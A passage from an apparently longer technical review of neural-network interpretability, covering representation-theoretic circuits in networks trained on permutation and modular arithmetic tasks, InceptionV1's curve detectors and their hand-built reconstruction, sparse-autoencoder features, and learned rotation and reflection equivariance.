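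This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for checking every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with no guarantee did not match the explanation, either because the neurons did not share one direction or because some pairs of corners were missing. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

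A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, since their way of turning the coset account into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Their own partial success is more informative, because every network they examined had the properties that the two earlier papers described, even the networks that nobody could yet fully explain.

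### Multiplication modulo a prime

Researchers can also miss a simple algorithm if they look at the weights in the wrong coordinates. The nonzero remainders modulo 113 form a group under multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, recounts that Furuta and colleagues found all Fourier frequencies in transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. Multiplication therefore seemed to need a different and messier method.

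Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 9 is 3², 27 is 3³, and 17 is 3⁵, because 3⁵ = 243 is 17 more than twice 113. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 9 × 27 is 3²⁺³, or 17 modulo 113. Relabeling each number by its exponent, called its discrete logarithm, turns the multiplication table modulo 113 into the addition table modulo 112.

Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues on this task, then computed the Fourier transform of its embedding with the numbers in their usual order and again with them ordered by discrete logarithm.

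| | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (0 if all frequencies are equally strong, near 1 if a few dominate) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The embedding is the same in both columns. A wave in the discrete logarithm looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order, because the logarithm jumps around from one number to the next. The task determines the reordering except for the choice of base, and using a base other than 3 would only rename the frequencies. At frequency 56 the wave alternates between 1 and −1, which makes it this group's version of the sign representation.

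Nguyen saw the same pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113 and in about 80% of random seeds at modulus 113. Nguyen doesn't explain what the other networks learned. Nguyen also reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network uses these waves to multiply is weaker than the corresponding evidence for addition. But a dense spectrum in the usual order clearly isn't a sign that a network lacks a compact algorithm. To find the right order, a researcher has to know which group the task involves.

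### Computing the destination before training

A researcher who knows the group may be able to predict part of the solution without looking at a trained network. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculate from the multiplication table alone which subspace the embeddings should end up in. On S₅, each embedding coordinate is a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation, and each irreducible representation of dimension d occupies d² of the 120 dimensions.

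Jeong and colleagues start from a symmetry of the task. Replacing a with ga and b with bh turns the answer ab into g(ab)h, which relabels the multiplication table without changing the task. They prove that a subspace respects this symmetry on both sides only if it consists of complete irreducible representations. They then pick the smallest subspace that respects the symmetry and whose representations together distinguish all the elements. On S₅, the standard and sign-standard representations tie for smallest, with 16 dimensions each. The theorem does not guarantee that training leads to either one, since nothing makes the network respect the symmetry during training.

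Jeong and colleagues then trained 20 networks on S₅ in the usual way. All of them had memorised the training pairs by step 390, but the median network reached 95% test accuracy only at step 64,050. When they kept the embeddings inside the predicted subspace throughout training, the median fell to step 150. When they placed the embeddings there at the start and then left them free, reaching 95% took 240 to 270 steps. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size never even fitted the training set.

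Starting the embedding only partly in the predicted subspace also sped up learning. A random starting embedding has about 13% of its squared size in that subspace. Jeong and colleagues raised this share by different amounts and fitted a curve to the results. The curve predicted a median of 63,158 steps for ordinary networks, within 1.4% of the observed value. Shifting the embedding towards a random subspace by the same amounts had no effect.

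They could also predict how badly a network would fail. A network confined to the sign representation can only distinguish even inputs from odd ones, so it can't get more than about 1 in 60 pairs right. When they removed every faithful representation, all ten networks they trained got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, as they had calculated in advance. Ordinary networks also rely mostly on the sign representation for much of the delay. At step 10,000, it accounted for 96% of the part of the logits that reflects the group's structure.

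Jeong and colleagues conclude that the delay in grokking is the time a network takes to find the right subspace. The experiments with a head start are good evidence that finding it limits how quickly networks generalise on these tasks. They do not show what drives the search, and weight decay still considerably changed how long the search took.

These results make the outcome for S₅ look less arbitrary than it did in 2023. Of the two tied representations, the same one won in all 20 ordinary runs. It was the one in the coset circuits, which suggests it is the standard representation. Jeong and colleagues say they don't know why it always wins, but the difference between 25 neurons and 100 is a plausible reason. The starting weights can still change which one wins. When Jeong and colleagues put 18% of the starting embedding in the losing subspace, instead of the usual 13%, that subspace won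 in all ten runs.

A network also learns more than the representation that wins the tie. The five-dimensional representations that Chughtai and colleagues found in some networks are faithful too, and the theorem does not exclude them. In 8 of the 20 runs, only 33% to 58% of the final embedding lay in the predicted subspace, yet these networks generalised fully. The evidence against strong universality therefore still holds, although the differences between runs are smaller and easier to explain than they first appeared.

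The prediction is much less specific for modular addition. When the modulus is 113, each of the 56 frequencies gives a faithful representation that occupies two dimensions, so 56 candidates tie instead of two. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on this task used between three and five frequencies, although the smallest subspace would contain only one. The calculation does not predict which frequencies a network will use.

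## How an image classifier detects curves

The networks for addition and permutations learn operations with exact mathematical definitions, so researchers could guess which waves or matrices to search for. InceptionV1 learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. No formula connects a photograph's pixels to its label, so researchers had to study the network's neurons first. In 2020, Olah estimated that he and his colleagues at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

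The ten curve detectors studied most closely are in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. None of the training labels refers to curves, so detecting them is useful only as input to later layers, which combine curves into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

Olah and colleagues point out that curve detectors fall between features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as ears and faces. A neuron that seems to detect an object may instead respond to a texture that usually appears with it. The same doubt applies to curve detectors, but researchers can draw as many curves as they need to test them.

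### What makes the neurons fire

The OpenAI team did its most detailed work on neuron 379 of mixed3b. One test was feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron fire more strongly. The result was always a curve, even when the team also optimised for variety among the images. Everything in these images is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the test shows that curves cause the neuron to fire. But it covers only extreme activations, and the neuron could respond to something else at ordinary ones.

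So the team also looked at ordinary photographs. The neuron has a separate activation at every position in an image. Its value before the ReLU is about −200 on average, and it is positive at only 11% of positions. Among those, large values are exponentially rarer than small ones. The team took random image patches from different parts of this range and found a gradual change:

| Value before the ReLU | Typical image patches |
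|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those from feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly off in orientation or flawed in some other way |
| Near zero | Straight lines, patches without arcs, some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

Many of the patches with the highest values show clocks, so the neuron might detect clocks rather than curves. To find out what the neuron responded to, the team split its value before the ReLU into the contributions of earlier neurons at each position, then converted these contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

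Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, then sorted more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and opposing curve (more than 45° off). The labels separated cleanly by activation, and patches that strongly activated the neuron were reliably curves. At weak activations, many patches seemed unrelated to curves.

Weak activations are so much more common than strong ones that they would make up almost all of a simple count, so the team weighted each activation by its size. One activation of 500 adds as much to the neuron's average activation as 100 activations of 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average activation.

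The remaining 45% is for patches that Cammarata had labelled as something else. The team attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. For many of these patches, the pictures of contributions revealed faint curves that he had missed. He had also looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The explanation is plausible, but the pictures are weak evidence for it because they show what the previous layer responded to. If earlier neurons fired by mistake along an arc, the picture would contain a curve that isn't in the photograph. Having several people label the same patches would be a better check.

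The photographs also don't show how many curves the neuron misses. Most of the patches Cammarata would label as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. This is partly because weak and zero activations are so common that even a low rate of labelling errors among them produces more errors than there are strong activations. The team therefore did not calculate what share of all curves the neuron detects.

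Drawings avoid the labelling problem because the person who draws a curve knows its radius and orientation. Some simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and fill made little difference. Tighter curves activated it over a wider range of orientations, as expected of a curve detector, because a tighter arc turns through more directions over the same length and a full circle contains a curve of every orientation.

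The neuron also responded partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, in a narrow band of orientations. To test whether it responds to any shape with the right orientation, the team drew angles. The neuron fired when either side of an angle lined up with part of its curve, and most strongly when both did. Rounding off the corner raised the activation further. The neuron therefore also responds to fragments of a curve, but more weakly than to the whole.

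To test the ten neurons together, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. As each photograph turned, that neuron's activation fell in a bell shape, and the next neuron began to fire as the first one stopped. This is good evidence that the neurons detect the same thing at different orientations. If each had responded to some object that happened to contain a curve, there would be no reason to expect a rotated clock or wheel to activate the next neuron in order.

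### From edges to curves

*Curve Circuits* explains how the network builds its curve detectors. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the network combines Gabor filters into rough line detectors, uses those to build line detectors and early curve detectors, and then combines these into the final curve detectors.

A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes. Used as weights on pixels, it gives a high total only when an edge has the same direction as the stripes, is in the right place, and has its light side on the light stripe. InceptionV1's first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and simple colour detectors. Neurons in the second layer add up the outputs of Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs with light and dark swapped, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker.

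Neurons that respond best to a single long line first appear in the third layer, where they make up about a quarter of the neurons. This layer also has detectors for tiny curves. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has larger early curve detectors, and mixed3b has the ten final curve detectors.

The weights at each of these later steps follow the same rule. A short piece of a curve is almost straight and runs along the tangent, the line that just touches the curve there. A curve detector can therefore have positive weights from line detectors arranged along the curve, each aligned with the tangent at its position.

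The top of a circle, for example, rises on the left, runs level in the middle and falls on the right. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from a rising-line detector on the left, a level-line detector in the middle and a falling-line detector on the right. The bottom of a circle falls on the left and rises on the right, so give the neuron weights of −1 from detectors for those two lines. With a constant of −0.5, and earlier detectors that output either 0 or 1, the neuron behaves as follows:

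| Shape | Calculation | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a circle | 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Angle shaped like a roof | 1 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Level straight line | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom of a circle | 1 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 |

These weights are invented, but they put the four shapes in the same order as neuron 379 does. Building a curve out of its tangents produces a partial response to lines and angles without requiring a second mechanism.

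The early curve detectors feed the final ones in a similar way. A final detector has positive weights from early curves of a similar orientation at every point along its own curve, and negative weights from early curves of the opposite orientation. If the early curve is slightly rotated, the positive weights are often larger towards the end of the curve where the two line up better. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show the weights between four early and four final detectors at 90° intervals. The same pattern repeats, turned by 90° each time. They chose these neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example doesn't show how tidy the pattern is on average.

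Early curve detectors respond weakly to curves 180° from their own orientation, which the OpenAI team calls an echo. The final detectors have no echoes, and the negative weights would also explain why. When the opposite curve appears, a final detector gets a weak positive signal from the echo of one early neuron and a strong negative signal from the early neuron that matches the curve, and the negative signal outweighs the positive one.

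The weights in these descriptions are calculated from the ones stored in the network. In mixed3a and mixed3b, signals pass through a narrow intermediate layer before they reach the five-by-five grids. Neurons in such a layer are often polysemantic, so researchers skip it by multiplying the weights on either side, which ignores a ReLU. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) warn in *Visualizing Weights* that such calculations can mislead. For example, some neurons in mixed3b detect the boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one, whichever side the pattern is on. Fine patterns both excite and inhibit these neurons, depending on position, but the two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied across layers, so the patterns seem not to matter.

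Voss and colleagues usually examine only the largest weights, because there are too many small ones to go through. They do not know how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on the rest. For the curve detectors, the large weights support a consistent explanation, which researchers can test by building a working copy.

### Setting the weights by hand

Olah wrote a small Python program to recreate the classifier's curve detectors. It filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with the curve detectors in the last layer. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the resulting network has around 50,000 parameters, and he set its weights from his understanding of the algorithm, without looking up the originals.

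Because the network contains many rotated copies of the same parts, a programmer doesn't have to choose all 50,000 numbers individually. A program can define one line detector or one curve detector and rotate it to make the others. The Alignment Newsletter estimates that this repetition reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. That leaves the equivalent of about 1,000 numbers, many of which follow from the tangent rule.

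The hand-set neurons responded to drawn curves in much the same way as the originals, but they lacked the originals' tolerance of colour and texture. This omission is significant for photographs, where a curve may be the edge of a red cup against a green wall of the same brightness, or the outline of a furry animal. The original neurons can respond to many such curves. Part of their colour tolerance comes from earlier neurons that respond to a change of colour. In InceptionV1, a line detector gets positive input from colour changes across its line, whatever the two colours are, and negative input from colour changes along it.

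The comparison was also easier than the corresponding test for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues put their fitted polynomials back into the trained network and found that its answers hardly changed. The hand-set curve detectors were compared with the originals only on drawings, which have no texture or clutter. A harder test would be to replace the originals inside InceptionV1 with the hand-set detectors and measure how well the network then classifies photographs. Accuracy would probably fall, because the hand-set detectors lack colour and texture tolerance, and the size of the drop would show how much of what the neurons compute is missing from the tangent rule.

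Even so, the tangent rule alone produced neurons with roughly the right responses to radius and orientation, so the rule is more than a pattern people read into the weights.

### Fragility, combing and gaps

The drawn curves also revealed a flaw in the detectors. A plot of activation against radius and orientation showed thin streaks, where changes to a curve that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. Edge detectors have the same problem as early as the second layer, so the final curve detectors may inherit it. The team varied only radius and orientation, and someone free to change every pixel could probably find worse cases.

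A second oddity is visible in the images from feature visualisation, where short lines stick out at right angles from the curve like the teeth of a comb. The neurons fire slightly more when these lines are present, an effect that the team calls combing. Line detectors show it too, as do curve detectors in other networks. The team offers several explanations and doesn't favour any of them:

- Many curves in photographs have perpendicular lines attached, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
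- Curve detectors may also help to detect fur.
- A perpendicular line contrasts more with the curve than a plain background does.
- Combing may be a by-product of how the network rejects stripes. A curve detector shouldn't fire for a repeating texture, so parallel lines next to the curve should reduce its activation. One way to arrange this is to give it some positive input from neurons that respond to perpendicular lines and that parallel lines switch off. The reduction then has a limit, because a ReLU neuron can't go below zero.

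If spokes and clock faces cause combing, a network trained on photographs without them should show less of it. If combing is instead a by-product of rejecting stripes, it should appear in almost any network that detects lines. The team found combing in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, but those photographs may still contain many wheels and clocks.

The third flaw is that the orientations of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b are unevenly spaced. Even spacing would put them 36° apart, but plots of their responses show two large gaps at the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones at the bottom. These gaps seem to conflict with the claim that the neurons together cover every orientation. The team pointed out that mixed3b also has double curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at two very different orientations, and that these help fill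 the gaps.

The count of ten also depends on which neurons qualify as curve detectors. Olah and colleagues don't count neurons that use curves to detect something more specific, such as circles or S-shapes. The next layer has a neuron that seems to detect upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so the team decided it is better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions.

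### The missing curve detectors

If the set of neurons has a gap, the network may still represent the missing feature across several neurons. Olah and colleagues had already found a feature spread out in this way in InceptionV1. A neuron in one of the later layers detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition. It allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

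If curves at the missing orientations are in superposition, no single neuron would respond to them clearly, but a particular combination of neurons would. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations x of a layer as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the current input. There are more directions than neurons, eight times as many in mixed3b. The same activations could be written as such a sum in countless ways, so training also penalises the total strength of the features. This penalty makes the autoencoder represent each input with a few features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons.

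Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and chose positions with large activations more often, since most positions contain plain background. Training used five billion activations. For mixed3b, training covered only the branch of the layer that has most of the curve detectors.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at several of the orientations that had no neuron. The network represented these curves in combinations of neurons that nobody had recognised as part of the family.

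Gorton examined one of the double curve detectors and found that it contributes mainly to three features: a curve at each of its two orientations, and a double curve. To test whether the double-curve feature was a failure of the method, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature became weaker at its maximum, while the two single-curve features became stronger. This suggests that the neuron combines two separate curve features. It also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses, and the network doesn't determine the right value.

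Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples, not a systematic survey. Gorton tested the new features with photographs, feature visualisation and drawn curves, the same kinds of test first used on neuron 379, but didn't remove the features to see what depends on them or trace the weights that build them. So for now, the evidence that the network uses them as curve detectors is weaker than the evidence for the original ten.

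Orientation varies continuously, but an autoencoder has to divide it into a limited number of features. With a larger dictionary, it might divide the same circle more finely and find still more curve detectors. A feature that fills a gap would then show that the layer's activations carry information about that orientation, but the number of features would depend as much on the autoencoder as on InceptionV1. It may be more accurate to say that the network represents a whole circle of orientations, much as the addition networks place numbers on a circle, and that ten of its neurons happen to lie close to points on it.

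On either reading, single neurons are good units for most of what the OpenAI team described. The autoencoder recovered features close to the known curve neurons without any information about them, so the choice to study those neurons was not arbitrary. But a search limited to neurons missed some curve detectors in the network's best-studied layer, and neurons that had looked uninterpretable help represent some of them. *Zoom In* defines features as directions, and the missing detectors fit that definition. *Curve Circuits* describes a circuit of connected neurons, so it doesn't yet explain how the network builds the missing detectors.

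## Rotated copies of features and the symmetry of their weights

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond to nearly the same curve at different orientations, and their incoming weights repeat one pattern at different angles. Olah and colleagues found many such families in the early layers of InceptionV1. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, they call this symmetry equivariance, a term from group theory.

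### What equivariance requires

Let f be the function that turns an image x into a layer's activations, and let g be any transformation in a group, such as a rotation. The function is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g and x. On the left, g transforms the image. On the right, it transforms the activations, though not necessarily in the same way. If the activations stay the same whatever g is, f is invariant.

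Convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 are equivariant to shifts by design. They use the same weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts each neuron's activations by a matching amount, apart from effects at the borders and in layers that skip positions. Their design does not make them equivariant to rotation.

For the curve detectors, f(x) is the list of ten activations at one position. The group consists of rotations about that position by multiples of 36°, and each rotation shifts the activations along the list. Suppose the activations for an image, in order of detector orientation, are 0, 3, 8, 3 and then six zeros. Rotating the image by 36° should give 0, 0, 3, 8, 3 and then five zeros.

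The real detectors do this only approximately. Their orientations are unevenly spaced, so a rotated curve can land at an angle that no neuron in the family matches. Olah and colleagues also warn that one neuron in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which someone studying only the others would miss. The pixel grid also adds error, since only quarter turns map a square grid exactly onto itself.

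The autoencoder features that Gorton found suggest that some of the missing copies may exist as combinations of neurons. If the network uses these combinations, a rotation mixes activations as well as moving them between neurons. The definition of equivariance allows this mixing. The addition networks, for example, show equivariance without any copies, because adding 1 to a turns the point (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)) through the angle w_k.

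The result of an equivariance test therefore depends on which transformations of the activations the test allows. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) concludes that ordinary image networks do not learn equivariant layers, even when training includes transformed images, but it limits this conclusion to a "naive" transformation of the activations. Its test rotated each neuron's activation map and compared the result with the same neuron's map for the rotated image. A perfect family of curve detectors would fail this test, because rotating the image moves the response to a different neuron.

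Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, allowed any linear transformation. They gave three networks images of simple shapes, applied quarter turns and flips to the images, and fitted matrices to predict the new activations from the old ones. The matrices explained more than 97% of the variance. This test is much easier to pass, since a matrix can mix all the neurons in a layer. The result shows that the activations change predictably, but not that the layer contains rotated copies.

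### Three kinds of circuit

Olah and colleagues sort the circuits they found by whether rotation changes the input features, the output features or both.

High-low frequency detectors are equivariant features built from invariant ones. Each responds to a boundary with a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. Its inputs come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine patterns and one for smooth areas, whatever their orientation. A detector for a fine pattern on the left has positive weights from the fine-pattern group on the left of its weight grid and from the smooth group on the right. The detector for a fine pattern at the top has the same weights, rotated by 90°.

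Other circuits instead build invariant features from equivariant ones. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, such as green on the left and purple on the right. The next layer combines them into centre-surround detectors, which respond to a green spot surrounded by purple, or the reverse. At the right edge of a green spot, green is on the left and purple on the right. At the top edge, green is below and purple above. So the centre-surround detector uses a differently oriented contrast detector at each point around the spot, and the grids of weights rotate from one input neuron to the next. Rotating the image changes which contrast detectors respond at each point but leaves their total input the same. Olah and colleagues note that this is the weight pattern of the high-low frequency detectors with inputs and outputs exchanged.

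In the circuit from early to late curve detectors, rotation changes both the inputs and the outputs. The sign of a weight depends on the angle between the two curves, so no single early detector excites all the late ones. The grids of weights also rotate with the curves.

A circuit can have one type of symmetry for rotation and another for hue. The circuit from colour contrast detectors to line detectors is equivariant to equivariant for rotation, but equivariant to invariant for hue, because the line detectors respond the same way regardless of which colours change.

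### Why the weights rotate

Suppose rotating the image moves neuron a's response to neuron a′ and neuron b's response to neuron b′, where b is in the layer after a. It also moves a point at position r, relative to b, to a new position r′. If b′ is to respond to the rotated image as b did to the original, it can get the same input from a′ at r′ as b got from a at r:

weight(a → b at r) = weight(a′ → b′ at r′)

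This covers all three kinds of circuit. If the input features are invariant, a′ is the same neuron as a, and if the output features are invariant, b′ is the same as b.

The equation greatly shortens the description of a circuit. Two families of ten neurons each have 100 grids of weights between them, but there are only ten different angles between an input and an output. Someone who understands one grid for each angle can work out the other 90 by rotation. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding one function pasted into many places in a program.

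The Alignment Newsletter gives a larger saving, about 50 times for the whole curve circuit, but includes no calculation. Ten rotations give a factor of ten, and because a curve is its own mirror image, reflection could roughly double that. The rest would have to come from repetition elsewhere in the circuit, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate. It also leaves out the considerable effort Olah and colleagues spent finding the families.

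Equal weights are enough to make a layer equivariant, but it is harder to determine whether an equivariant network must have them. Rotating an image before it enters the network has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights the other way. So if the network gives the same outputs for rotated images, the original and rotated weights compute the same function. If two sets of weights can compute the same function only when they contain the same neurons in a different order, then the rotated weights must be a reordering of the original ones, so every neuron has its rotated copies in the same layer.

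Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove a general version of this for every layer. Their theorem requires the weights to be identifiable, which means that the function determines them up to harmless changes such as reordering, once redundant neurons are set aside. Mathematicians have proved this for some activation functions, but for deep ReLU networks it is an open problem. One obstacle is the identity

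ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

which lets a pair of neurons pass a signal on without bending it. Such pairs can be replaced by quite different pairs that pass on the same information.

Shahverdi and colleagues saw the effect in small networks trained to reproduce photographs, with a penalty for handling mirror images differently. One network used tanh, an S-shaped function for which identifiability has been proved. Its first-layer neurons were mostly symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the signs reversed. Another used GELU, a smoothed ReLU that obeys the same identity, and many of its neurons had negated copies instead of mirrored ones. The best linear prediction of a mirrored image's first-layer activations had a typical error of 3% for tanh and 40% for GELU. The GELU error fell to 11% after one more set of weights, which can recombine the pairs.

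Rotated copies are therefore not mathematically necessary in InceptionV1, which uses ReLU. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give a simple counterexample, a network whose last weights are all zero. It is invariant to any transformation of its input, whatever its earlier neurons do. They also describe a more realistic exception, in which every image in a dataset shows an important feature at several orientations at once, so a network only needs to detect one of them.

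Bökman and Kahl found that ordinary classifiers come close to having mirrored copies of their features throughout. They flipped all the filters of ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, from left to right, reordered the neurons to match the original network as well as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every neuron had an exact mirrored partner with matching connections, averaging would change nothing. With two standard training recipes, accuracy fell by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 20 points when merging two separately trained ResNet50s. When they added a training penalty for answering differently on mirrored images, accuracy fell by less than half a point.

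This is good evidence for symmetric weights because it tests all the layers together, in a network that the theorem does not cover. But it applies only to left-right reflection, and it is weaker for networks trained without labels, which lost more accuracy when merged with their mirror images.

### Hue, scale and reflection

A curve looks the same only after a full turn, but a line looks the same after half a turn, and some hatched textures after a quarter turn. Families of detectors for lines and these textures therefore cover a smaller range of angles than families of curve detectors.

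Hue also forms a circle. InceptionV1 has centre-surround detectors for many hues up to its seventh or eighth layer. The connections between these detectors depend on how far apart their hues are. A detector excites those for the same hue, inhibits those for slightly different hues and, in later layers, has almost no effect on those for very different hues. Earlier layers have already separated very different hues, so there is little left to inhibit.

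The hue and orientation of a colour contrast detector can't be treated as two independent circles. Shifting both hues halfway round the colour wheel turns a detector for green beside purple into one for purple beside green, and so does rotating the detector by 180°.

Copies of circle detectors at different sizes usually appear in different layers, with small circles in early layers and large ones later. The same pattern of weights turns small curves into small circles and large curves into large circles. But the sizes don't form a group in the way rotations do, because repeatedly enlarging a circle never returns it to its original size, and the network covers only a limited range of sizes.

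In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and left-right pairs become frequent. These include pairs of detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, for S-shaped curves, and for a person standing on either side of an animal. A plausible reason is that a short curve can occur at any angle, but photographs are mostly taken upright, so a dog is about as likely to face left as right and much less likely to be upside down.

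The same kinds of circuit appear with reflection in place of rotation. One neuron that detects a person beside an animal has positive weights from person detectors on its left side, while its mirror-image partner has them on the right. Other neurons combine detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads to detect a dog's head facing either way.

Olah and colleagues also group together some features that differ in snout length, or in whether they detect a human or a dog. Here "equivariance" is little more than an analogy, because no simple operation on an image turns its dogs into people, so f(g·x) has no clear meaning. The circuits in these families resemble each other, but one cannot be derived exactly from another.

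### A network with sixteen forced rotations

People are good at seeing patterns, and Olah and colleagues worried that they might be fooling themselves about the families. So they built a network, roughly based on InceptionV1, whose design imposed the symmetry. Half the neurons came in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half were invariant to rotation. They trained it on ImageNet and looked at what it had learned.

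The layer corresponding to mixed3b contained counterparts of several families from InceptionV1: detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp bumps in an outline, and fur that parts in a particular direction. The design guaranteed that there would be copies, so their presence proves nothing, but it did not determine which features would have them. Many of the features with copies were ones that InceptionV1 had learned to copy without being forced to.

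The researchers made the comparison by eye and did not count how many families lacked a counterpart. They also call the network's test accuracy "abysmal", and a better classifier might have learned something else. They had not tried to tune the network, so its low accuracy is not evidence that forced symmetry does harm. Bökman and Kahl found almost no loss of accuracy when they forced reflection symmetry. Their classifier with built-in mirrored copies got 89.9% of test images right, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary network with twice as many weights. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports that networks whose internal features follow shifts of the image more closely tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, though this is only a correlation.

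### From copies to waves

The argument that weights must contain rotated copies also leads to the waves in the addition networks when it is applied to a different kind of neuron. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) study networks whose output does not change when a group acts on the input.

Take a neuron that receives a list of p numbers, x₀ to x_{p−1}, and suppose its weights w₀ to w_{p−1} are complex numbers. It responds to the size of the weighted sum:

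|w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_{p−1}x_{p−1}|

Multiplying all the weights by a complex number u of size 1 leaves the neuron's response unchanged, and no other change to the weights does. Shifting the input cyclically is equivalent to shifting the weights the other way. So if the neuron is invariant to cyclic shifts of its input, the shifted weights must equal the original ones multiplied by some u of size 1. Each weight is then a fixed multiple of its neighbour. Wang and colleagues derived this condition from the gradients in addition networks, and its solutions are the Fourier waves.

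The result makes sense because shifting a signal changes the starting angle of each wave in it but not the wave's strength, so a neuron that measures the strength of one wave is invariant to shifts. Modular addition has a symmetry of this type because raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the answer unchanged. For groups in which order matters, Marchetti and colleagues show that the weights form an irreducible representation, multiplied by a fixed matrix.

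So in both arguments, the transformed weights must equal the original weights up to a harmless change. The weights form a family of copies if that change is a reordering of neurons, and a wave if it is multiplication by a complex number.

Bökman and Kahl prove that an invertible linear transformation passes through a ReLU layer unchanged only if it reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. This favours representing a symmetry with copies of a feature, since rotating a cosine and a sine into each other does not meet the condition. The embedding of an addition network can use waves because no ReLU acts on it directly. The network's ReLU neurons behave rather like curve detectors. Neurons with the same frequency have different starting angles, and adding 1 to both a and b approximately moves each activation to a neuron with the next angle. A Fourier transform connects the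 description in terms of copies to the one in terms of waves, since moving activations one place along a circular list changes only the starting angles of the waves that make up the list.

The theorem's assumptions do not hold for an ordinary image classifier:

- The output must be exactly invariant to a finite group. A classifier may give the same label to a photograph and its mirror image, but usually not with identical logits, and it has little reason to tolerate large rotations.
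- The first layer must have complex weights, whereas InceptionV1's are real. A pair of real neurons can play the part of one complex neuron, but nothing in the design pairs them.
- For deep networks, the theorem also requires a smooth activation function and first-layer weight vectors at right angles to one another. ReLU has a corner, and ordinary training does not impose right angles.
- The group must move every input position. Rotating an image leaves its centre in place, and Marchetti and colleagues expect only a partial version of the result in that case.

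The predicted waves also extend across the whole input, whereas the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer are waves confined to a small patch. Marchetti and colleagues say that the theory would need to be extended to cover such local features. The theory describes weights that are already invariant and does not show that training finds such weights. It gives a reason to expect wave-like features in image networks, but it does not yet derive the Gabor filters or the curve detectors.

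### Detecting symmetries automatically

Olah and colleagues found their families by looking through neurons one at a time. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automates much of this work for mixed3b. The method makes 32 versions of each photograph, using 16 rotations with and without a flip, and records the activations at the matching point in each. An autoencoder then learns to predict all 32 sets of activations from those for the original photograph. Each feature it learns has 32 blocks, one for each version, which describe how the feature appears there.

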